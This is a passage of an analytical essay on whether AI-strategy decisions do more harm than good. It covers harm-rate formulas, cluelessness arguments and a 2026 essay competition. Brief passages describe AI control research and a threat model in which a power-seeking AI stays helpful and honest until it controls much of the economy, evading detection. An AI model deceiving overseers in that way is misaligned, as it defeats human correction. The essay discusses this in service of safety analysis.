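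To model this idea, let *b* be the chance of a good outcome by default, and suppose an action disturbs events so much that the outcome is drawn again, with a chance *c* of being good. The action turns a bad outcome into a good one with probability (1 − *b*)*c*, and a good outcome into a bad one with probability *b*(1 − *c*). The first probability minus the second is *c* − *b*, so the action helps on average only if *c* is larger than *b*.

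| Default chance of a good outcome (*b*) | Chance after the disturbance (*c*) | Bad becomes good | Good becomes bad | Harms as a share of outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 35% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 50% |

The first row is like a random change to a healthy body, and the fourth is like a risky operation on a patient who will probably die without it. A good default can push the harm rate far above 50%, which a long causal chain cannot do.

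People who think AI will probably end in disaster can argue that their situation is like the one in the fourth row. No process comparable to natural selection has tuned AI development to turn out well for humanity. Companies compete for customers and investors, which rewards safety only where customers or governments demand it. On this view, there is much more room to improve the outcome than to make it worse.

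But people in the field disagree widely about the default. Karnofsky thinks things are about as likely to go well as badly even if humanity remains reckless, which puts *b* at about 50%. At that level, a blind disturbance is as likely to do harm as good, and a strategist needs skill to do better. For someone who sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control and no other serious danger, *b* is close to 100% and almost any large disturbance is a mistake.

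A low *b* isn't enough to decide the question either, as the last row of the table shows. Whatever makes the default bad, such as a race between companies, may still be there after the disturbance. Closing one laboratory might move its staff and investors to another, leaving *c* no higher than *b*. The model also has only two outcomes, so it leaves out the possibility that an action could make a bad future even worse. A pessimist therefore needs evidence about *c*, which has to come from examining the particular action.

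### Deliberate planning

Most AI strategists choose actions they think will help, rather than acting at random. Defenders of safety research sometimes compare this to two equally skilled teams preparing for a complicated board game. One team spends an hour studying the rules and planning for different situations, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team is more likely to win, even though it has had no feedback and some of its ideas will turn out to be bad.

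How far below 50% planning brings the harm rate depends on how good the plans are. Suppose a strategist's estimates and the true effects both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of *r* between them. An estimate then has the wrong sign with probability

arccos(*r*)/π,

where arccos gives the angle, in radians, whose cosine is *r*.

| Correlation between estimates and true effects | Wrong sign |
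|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 14% |

The board-game argument supports a harm rate below 50%, because planning beats guessing if estimates have any positive correlation with the true effects. But the argument is equally consistent with rates of 47% and 14%. In the ten-year count of medical reversals, between 17% and 35% of the practices that made a difference were harmful. To match that, AI strategists' estimates would need a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.85 with the true effects, which is a lot to expect without feedback.

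The comparison with a board game is also too favorable to AI strategy in one respect. A board game's rules are complete and stay the same during play, whereas AI strategists know only some of the rules, and other people keep changing them. If the rules they don't know matter most, *r* could be close to zero. It could even be negative if strategists share a mistaken assumption, as it was for the typhoid doctor whose examinations spread the disease. This is the argument from deep uncertainty, meaning uncertainty so severe that reasonable people could disagree about which probabilities to use.

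Planning is also safer than acting on a plan. Thinking about what would happen if a programmer accidentally reversed a model's goal takes little more than the researcher's time. Publishing the analysis could change what other people work on, and whether that is good may depend on which risks they neglect as a result.

A second comparison concerns how specific the possible harm is. A firefighter hosing a burning wall doesn't stop just because the water might have unknown consequences. The benefit is clear, the worry is vague, and letting the fire burn would have unknown consequences too. By this argument, a project with a clear benefit should go ahead unless someone can describe an equally clear harm. Many AI projects do carry a clear risk, such as speeding up AI or concentrating power. Supporters and doubters can therefore agree on the principle and still disagree about how many projects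 it covers. It probably covers more technical projects than policy projects, because almost any policy gives power to someone.

### Correcting a strategy midway

A strategist who notices that a decision is doing harm may be able to reverse it. Toner doesn't expect the future to follow any of the paths people now imagine, so she recommends preparing many possible measures and gathering enough information to see which are needed. She thinks the world muddled through competently with nuclear weapons, helped by an international treaty and a huge monitoring system.

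The value of correction can be added to the break-even formula. Let *d* be the probability that a review catches a harmful project, and *s* the share of the harm that is already permanent by then. The expected size of the harm falls from *L* to

*L*(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)).

If reviews catch 60% of harmful projects, and only a quarter of the harm from those projects is permanent, the expected harm falls to 0.55*L*. If reviews also wrongly end 20% of good projects, and each loses three-quarters of its benefit, the expected benefit falls to 0.85*G*. When the original harm is three times the benefit, these reviews raise the break-even harm rate from 25% to 34%, so a strategist who can correct mistakes can accept a somewhat higher chance of harm.

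If 90% of the harm is permanent by the time of the review, correction hardly helps, and the break-even rate is only 26%. Several kinds of AI decision could have permanent effects. Nobody can withdraw a published method. Toner notes that the first version of an advanced AI is expensive, but that many groups can build an equivalent within a few years. Any safeguard that depends on only a few companies having the technology will therefore stop working. She proposes using those years to prepare defences, such as protection against engineered diseases. Corrections would have to be made in the same period, which she accepts could be too short. Power concentration may be even harder to undo, because the people who would have to give up power would also control the means of forcing them to.

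Detection is the other weak point. Karnofsky thinks feedback on technical safety work has improved greatly. For example, researchers can now train a model to deceive and measure whether a method detects the deception. But he also argues that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to remain helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of most of the economy. In that case, *d* would be close to zero until correction was no longer possible.

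He is more hopeful about the period before then. If people can get useful work out of AI systems of roughly human ability, even a few months could provide the equivalent of millions of years of human labour, some of it on safety. People might then be able to correct earlier decisions that turned out badly. That depends on whether the AI systems are trustworthy enough to do the work, which earlier decisions may also have affected.

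### Judging a particular decision

These arguments apply to some AI decisions much more than others, so a single rate for all of them would hide large differences. The table lists features to look for in a specific decision.

| Feature | Moves the harm rate down | Moves the harm rate up |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the outcome | Few steps, with early ones that people can check | Many steps that nobody can observe |
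| Who can act | One body, after hearing from doubters | Any one of many groups, without the others' agreement |
| Other risks | The decision reduces them or leaves them alone | The decision reduces one risk by increasing another |
| Response | Others have no easy substitute and no reason to do less themselves | Others can copy, evade or reduce their own efforts |
| Default | Things will probably go badly, for reasons the decision removes | Things will probably go well, or the causes of trouble will remain |
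| Correction | Harm shows early and people can undo it | Harm stays hidden or becomes permanent |

Research on finding hidden goals in AI models does fairly well on this list. Researchers can check whether a method works on models they have altered themselves, the results could reduce two risks at once, and a developer can stop using a method that fails. Its main weakness is that success may encourage companies to release models sooner. Founding another company to build the most powerful AI does much worse. Any group with enough money can do it even if others think it unwise, rivals are likely to speed up in response, and closing the company would not easily restore the earlier situation. A high chance of disaster by default would favour founding the company only if the company also removed some of the causes of disaster.

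Permanence affects the size of a harm as well as how often it occurs, so it can make a decision a bad bet even when the harm rate is low. The other features overlap too, which makes it easy to count one problem twice. Suppose someone starts with a harm rate of 10% and triples the odds of harm because rivals will respond, which gives 25%. If she triples the odds again because the causal chain is long, the rate becomes 50%. But if the links most likely to fail depend on those same rivals, she has counted one danger twice, and 25% was the better estimate.

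## The argument that no rate can be estimated

Adjusting a harm rate for a particular decision requires a starting rate and a rough idea of how much each feature of the decision changes it. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has either when a decision is meant to improve the very long run. They call this cluelessness. Manski's bounds show how little anyone can conclude about untested cases without further assumptions, and these philosophers add that nobody has good grounds for choosing those assumptions.

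### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness in 2016. In one, which she calls simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect an act to have one unforeseen effect than the opposite effect, so the two possibilities cancel out and we can ignore them. Suppose you hold a door open for a stranger. She gets home a few seconds later, which may change when she conceives a child and therefore which child is born. One of that child's descendants could become a tyrant, but a tyrant could just as easily descend from the child she would have had if you had let the door close.

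Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons for and against an action and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children from malaria, but they may also change the size of a country's population, which could help later generations in some ways and harm them in others. Founding an AI laboratory fits this description too. Rivals might copy its safety practices, but it might also speed up the race. These effects work through different mechanisms, and nothing guarantees that they balance.

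A harm rate of 50% describes simple cluelessness well. In a case of complex cluelessness, someone who writes down 50% claims that the reasons are equally strong, which she doesn't know.

### Unawareness and sets of probabilities

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, extends this worry to every decision made for the sake of impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. His argument has three premises:

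- **Normative.** To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect that A's value would be higher, lower or the same.
- **Empirical.** Our understanding really is that coarse for any two actions we might compare.

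He concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. The empirical premise rests on unawareness, which means having conceived of some possible consequences only vaguely or not at all. "AI takes over", for example, covers many possible futures, some far worse than others.

To model this, DiGiovanni lists the possibilities we have thought of and adds a catch-all for everything else. He then divides each one into more specific versions and gives each version a value. Because we can't say how likely the versions are, he uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and calculates each action's expected value under every distribution. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. If each action has the higher expected value under some distribution, the two are incomparable.

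When harms and benefits are equally large, the break-even formula favours acting if less than half of the outcomes that make a difference are harmful. If the distributions in the set give harm rates between 20% and 40%, acting is better under all of them, so the imprecision doesn't matter. If the rates run from 20% to 60%, acting is better under some distributions and worse under others, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. Lowering the range to 19% to 59% would still leave them incomparable, whereas someone who puts the rate at exactly 50% should act once it falls to 49%.

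The argument therefore depends on which distributions belong in the set. In *AMA* (2026), a session in which DiGiovanni answered readers' questions, someone asked about this on behalf of the AI model Claude, using a case from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey there is one equally biased towards black. DiGiovanni agreed that a coin drawn from the urn has a probability of exactly one half of landing grey, even though its bias is unknown. He had no complete rule for other cases, but he advised setting probabilities in the usual way and, wherever the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all.

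DiGiovanni doesn't think the catch-all is like the urn. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they have missed may differ systematically from the ones they have found. A reader of *Cluelessness* replied that anyone who knows which way an estimate is biased should correct it. That would work if all the biases pointed the same way, but DiGiovanni thinks they point in both directions and that nobody knows which are stronger.

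### Four futures and one intervention

DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which tries to let people use AI systems safely even if the systems are inclined to misbehave. He sorts long-run futures into four kinds, shaped by rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or anything else. To calculate the research's value, one would multiply how much it changes the probability of each kind by how good that kind of future is, then add the four results.

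In one version, control research makes a future shaped by rogue AI two percentage points less likely. Half of this probability goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 points go to malevolent humans and 0.9 points go to other futures. On an arbitrary scale, the four futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0. The net effect is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the value of the benevolent human future falls from 2.0 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the total becomes −0.0122. The research is then harmful instead of helpful, although its effect on the probabilities is the same. DiGiovanni gives two other pairs in which the sign changes for other reasons.

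| What he changes | From | To | Net effect before | Net effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future shaped by benevolent humans | 2.0 | 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of a future shaped by rogue AI | 0.5 points lower | 0.5 points higher | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Effect on the chance of a future shaped by benevolent humans | 0.2 points higher | 0.04 points higher | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

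In the last two rows, the probability of "other" futures changes too, so that the changes still add up to zero.

The first row shows why a frequency alone can't determine whether control research is beneficial. If researchers could observe thousands of worlds with the research and thousands without it, they would learn how much it changes the chance of each future, but not how good each future is. The sign in this example turns positive when the benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the future shaped by AI. Whether it is worth that much depends partly on facts, such as how carefully people would reflect before fixing their values permanently, and partly on ethical questions, such as how much the experiences of AI minds count. Trials of heart drugs largely avoid this problem because almost everyone agrees that dying is worse than surviving.

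An AI strategist who only wants to prevent AI from taking over can avoid it too, because she doesn't need to compare the four futures. The second row still applies to her, since control research might make companies complacent or speed up AI development. But a frequency would answer her question if anyone could collect one. So the claim that a rate is impossible even in principle applies much more to the total long-run good than to the risk of a particular disaster.

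All the inputs are guesses, as DiGiovanni says, and if their ranges include both positive and negative values, the results will too. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one in which work to reduce AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks, partly on historical evidence, that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire.

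### From past reversals to undiscovered ones

Altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project, and DiGiovanni infers that more probably remain undiscovered. This is a pessimistic induction, like the philosophers' argument that today's scientific theories are probably false because most earlier ones were.

In July 2026, Ben West asked DiGiovanni in *AMA* for the clearest example of people being confident that something was good, learning of a new consideration, and becoming confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. People who give up beef partly replace it with meat from smaller animals such as chickens, and it takes many more of these to produce the same number of calories. He guessed that many people who care about animal welfare thought the campaigns clearly good before they heard this argument and clearly bad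 afterwards.

DiGiovanni thinks that most people who made early efforts to warn others about the dangers of advanced AI considered those efforts robustly positive. West guessed that most of them had always allowed for a substantial chance of harm. He pointed out that Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger that drawing attention to a risk makes it worse. He also remembered someone telling him in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more harm than good for this reason. The beef argument was old too, since he thought he had first read it in a 2007 post by Brian Tomasik. West thought that in both cases people knew of the danger, though they may have misjudged it.

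DiGiovanni replied that people can know of a danger in general terms and still give it too little weight because they haven't worked out the specific ways it could happen. He counts such cases as unawareness, which makes his list of examples longer but less informative. Someone has vaguely imagined almost every danger in advance, so an ordinary misjudgment can count as unawareness.

West also had the impression that the discovery of crucial considerations was slowing down. He said that people in effective altruism used to talk about them a lot and now mostly refine ideas they already had in 2016, though he conceded that they might just be bad at finding new ones. Another participant thought a young movement was the wrong place to look and gave gunpowder as an example instead. Alchemists developed it while searching for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. Gunpowder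 is a better example of true unawareness, but it is little help in estimating how often people who deliberately look for hidden harms still miss them.

The pessimistic induction also relies on a borrowed rate, because it treats the considerations people have already discovered as a reference class for the undiscovered ones. Nobody has counted how many considerations people examined without changing their minds, and reversals are easier to remember, just as the deadly antiarrhythmic drugs are better remembered than drugs that worked as expected. The induction works only if past considerations are evidence about future ones. In that case, a careful count should be better evidence than a handful of examples, and something like a rate can be estimated after all.

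DiGiovanni can answer that he only needs to show that current verdicts are unreliable to an unknown degree. But a history of reversals can't justify suspending judgment by itself. As with long causal chains, if each further reversal is less likely than not, even many of them only bring the chance of being wrong close to 50%. A verdict with a 40% chance of being reversed is still more likely right than wrong. To justify suspending judgment, DiGiovanni must also claim that no single probability, or narrow range of them, is justified.

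In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Sherri Roush examines what such an argument would have to show in science. The pessimist must show that our predecessors' unreliability is evidence of our own, and then explain why believing ourselves unreliable should make us less confident in a particular theory. Roush uses calibration to supply the second part. If it has rained on 60% of the days when you gave rain a 30% chance, you should raise your next 30% forecast to 60%. In the same way, scientists who learn that 20% of their well-supported theories turn out false should be 80% confident in the next one, rather than dropping to 50% or giving up having an opinion.

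She thinks the pessimist fails at the first part, because scientists today use different methods from their predecessors. One method is more reliable than another if it catches errors the other misses and misses none that the other catches. Her example, from Bertrand Russell, is a man who has jumped off a 60-storey building and says "So far, so good" as he passes the 40th floor. Someone who also uses what is known about other falling objects won't conclude that he is safe. Scientists have added control groups, randomization and much better statistics over the centuries, so earlier failures may be weak evidence about today's theories.

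AI strategists can't use this defence as easily, because their decisions lack randomization and control groups. They do search more deliberately than the alchemists did for ways a plan could backfire, which probably catches some errors. But a strategist in 2026 who judges a new laboratory by argument and analogy is using much the same method as OpenAI's founders did in 2015. The record of the last decade is therefore more relevant to her than the history of chemistry is to a modern chemist.

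### Bounding the chance of a reversal

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni, which received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges were DiGiovanni, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, the former head of the Center on Long-Term Risk. They withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because their minds had "not been significantly changed". This is some evidence that the essays contained no decisive objection, but a verdict from neutral judges would be stronger evidence, because all three had worked on cluelessness before.

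In his own entry, *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), West argues that much of what DiGiovanni calls unawareness is unfinished thinking. Someone may know that chickens are smaller than cows, and that people who give up beef eat more chicken, without having combined these facts into the beef argument. Similarly, a chess player knows the rules and can see the board, which together determine the consequences of every move, but hasn't worked them all out.

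Let *v* be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and *R* the expected squared change in that estimate if the person went on thinking forever. West assumes that a rational person can't predict the direction in which further thought will move the estimate. If she could, she should already have moved it. Under that assumption *R* is also the variance of the final estimate around the current one, and a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

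P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + (*v*/√*R*)²).

The table shows the bound for *v* = 1. For comparison, the last column gives the chance of a reversal if the final estimate follows a bell curve, which West doesn't assume.

| Typical future change (√*R*) | West's upper bound | Chance under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% |

To use the bound, someone has to estimate *R* from how much her view has moved so far. West's method works if the largest considerations come first. In his example, people choosing between two AI safety projects first ask how quickly each could finish and how useful its results would be, and only much later which one a friend would find cooler. West accepts that the friend's opinion could turn out to matter most, for instance if the friend is an influential politician. He claims only that people first consider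 what looks most important according to their own picture of the world.

West's bound on the chance of a reversal depends heavily on the order in which considerations arrive. Suppose four considerations have moved an estimate by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 units, that it now stands at 1, and that each future consideration will be half as large as the one before. The bound is then 8%. If there is also a 10% chance that one more consideration as large as the first turns up, equally likely to favour either side, the bound rises to 63%. The true chance of a reversal is only about 5%, because the large consideration would have to turn up and also favour the other side. West's formula is therefore very cautious, but even a 10% chance of one large, late consideration makes the bound too high to be reassuring.

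The evidence is mixed on whether later considerations matter less than earlier ones. Each step of Bostrom's deliberation ladder on nanotechnology is weighty enough to reverse the one before, so the corrections don't appear to shrink. West's impression that new crucial considerations have become rare since 2016 supports the view that they do, but he admits that a persuasive data set would be hard to construct.

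More importantly, he admits that his bound covers only what people could work out from information they already have, and he thinks the most convincing reversals involved facts that nobody knew at the time. Many of the surprises in AI strategy also involved such facts. Christiano could not have worked out in 2017, just by thinking, how large a language model had to be for his more advanced methods to work, or how the public would react to ChatGPT.

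West also uses the chess engine Stockfish to show that a reasoner can know when to stop. The engine changes its preferred move on the 16th round of search, changes back on the 18th, and plays the move after it has stayed the same for three rounds. Pedro Afonso objected in the comments that such rules work because developers have tuned engines on a great many games, and that engines can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. Jim Buhler asked whether the argument would survive if the player couldn't see the opponent's pieces. West replied that the inequality holds for any game, but conceded that the estimate of *R* depends on experience with similar cases, which AI strategists have very little of.

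### Simulated agents

Some critics say that acting on precise best guesses works better in practice than suspending judgment. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tests this with simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and all the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results and endorses the argument.

In the first simulation, agents could choose a safe option worth zero or one of ten interventions, about half of them harmful. Whenever an agent tried an intervention, it received a noisy signal of that intervention's value. Each of the 300 runs lasted 500 steps.

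| Agent | How it chose | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Used a single probability distribution | About 661 |
| Free-picking | Used a set of distributions and picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out | About 670 |
| Defaulting | Used the same set, but acted only if an intervention beat the safe option under every distribution | 0 |
| Random | Picked interventions at random | Near 0 |

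The difference between the top two is no larger than chance would produce. The defaulting agent never acted in any run because its estimates were too wide to justify it, and without acting it learned nothing that could narrow them. The free-picking agent began with eleven options it couldn't rule out and ended with one.

The second simulation removed the feedback. An agent made one decision on evenly balanced evidence and never saw the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. *The Learning Trap* therefore concedes that DiGiovanni is right about isolated decisions without feedback.

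The third simulation compares two policies over a number of steps, *T*. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit per step or enter an unfamiliar one. If the new field turns out to be favourable, it is worth 2 units per step. If not, the agent loses 50 units once and returns. Entering is better when the probability that the field is favourable exceeds

51/(*T* + 51).

This threshold is 84% for 10 steps, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500. Suppose the agent can say only that the probability is between 15% and 90%. With 500 steps, entering is better across the whole range, so the agent can choose without a precise probability. With 250 steps, the threshold is 17%, and the two policies are incomparable again.

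The result depends heavily on the agent being able to retreat. If the agent instead could not leave an unfavourable field and lost 1 unit at every later step, entering would be worthwhile only when the field was more than 67% likely to be favourable, however long the horizon. Publishing a dangerous method or starting an arms race is closer to this version, while trying out a safety technique inside a laboratory is closer to the original.

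DiGiovanni made three objections in the comments. He said he had never recommended inaction by default, because someone who is clueless about total consequences can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. He also argued that the third simulation assumes people learn about all the considerations that could change the sign, which is much harder than learning about *some* new ones. Finally, nobody knows how many steps are left, and if the horizon is very uncertain, the comparison between exploring and staying at home may again have no answer. dan.pandori accepted the point about inaction and thought the rest of the disagreement was empirical, about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less so.

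### Where the line falls

Richard Ngo objected that everyday decisions involve unawareness too, yet nobody suspends judgment about them. DiGiovanni answers that our understanding is too coarse to compare options when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Everyday comparisons usually don't depend on such choices, because people know the mechanisms well and have a record of success.

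*The Train to Arbitraryland*, another competition entry, is a story about where that point lies, in which a train's stations represent increasingly realistic decisions. At the first station, a passenger must decide whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Later decisions include whether to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to do so, stop a group of bioengineers from releasing a deadly pandemic, and persuade the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

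Each further consideration makes it a little less clear that the obvious choice is right. A failed attempt to destroy humanity might teach the survivors to prevent a successful one, so preventing the first attempt could leave people less prepared, just as putting out every small forest fire can lead to a larger one. This hardly matters if the attacker is a superintelligence that will almost certainly succeed, but it matters more if the attacker is weaker. A campaign about nuclear weapons might also distract from AI or make rival governments suspicious.

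Anyone who refuses to press the button accepts that the total good can sometimes guide a decision. DiGiovanni must then show that it can't guide any decision people really face. The story's most sceptical character believes this but admits that she can't say where the line falls between decisions the total good can guide and those it can't. The story doesn't identify a real decision that the total good can guide, either. One reader also pointed out that the button is an easy case only because its description includes its long-run result, which is never given for a real decision.

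The same approach could help with AI strategy even if nobody can locate the line. Whether it does more good than harm to fix a flaw that would let anyone steal a dangerous model seems to depend on fewer arbitrary assumptions than whether founding a rival company does.

### Choosing despite incomparability

Elliott Thornley won first prize for showing that some actions can be ruled out even under DiGiovanni's own rule. In a simplified example with two probability distributions, action A is worth +10 under the first and −10 under the second, action B is worth −10 and +10, and action C is worth −1 under both. C is incomparable with A and with B. But tossing a coin between A and B is worth 0 under both distributions, which is better than C. So impartial altruism does justify preferring the coin toss to C, and C can be ruled out. The remaining actions may still include some that look excellent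 under one distribution and terrible under another. In *Results*, one of the judges gave the example of staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory, which looks best under one distribution, while leaving to campaign for a pause looks best under another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects that the rule is too sensitive. If an action looks better under a thousand distributions but worse under one, the rule gives no verdict. He proposes measuring how much better one action looks by dividing the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If acting is worth between −1 and 5 and not acting is worth between −2 and 2, the midpoints are 2 and 0, the half-widths are 3 and 2, and acting is better to degree 0.4. If the worst case for acting is −5, the degree falls to zero. One judge doubted that anyone knows the ends of these ranges well enough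 for the measure to guide a choice.

The other second-prize essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, defends a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about. In this form, one considers how a decision affects each person and counts only the people for whom the effect is clear. Two judges doubted that this would settle many real choices. A donation for bed nets, for example, seems likely to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the balance remains unclear.

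Gregory Lewis defends best guesses more directly. He argues that people should follow their intuitions about which action is better if those intuitions are right even slightly more often than chance. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that they are when the question is about total long-run consequences. Forecasters' success with near-term events is weak evidence that they are, and biases in which possibilities people notice are evidence against it.

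The earlier formula for planning shows that the two sides may differ only slightly in what they assume about *r*, the correlation between a strategist's estimates and the true effects. If she is sure that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.3, her harm rate is 40% to 47%, and she should act if the stakes are equal. If *r* might be as low as −0.1, the range extends to 53%, and DiGiovanni's rule does not determine whether she should act. A good record on short-term questions about AI would make a negative correlation less plausible, at least for decisions whose main effects come within a few decades, but no one has a record of predicting effects over billions of years.
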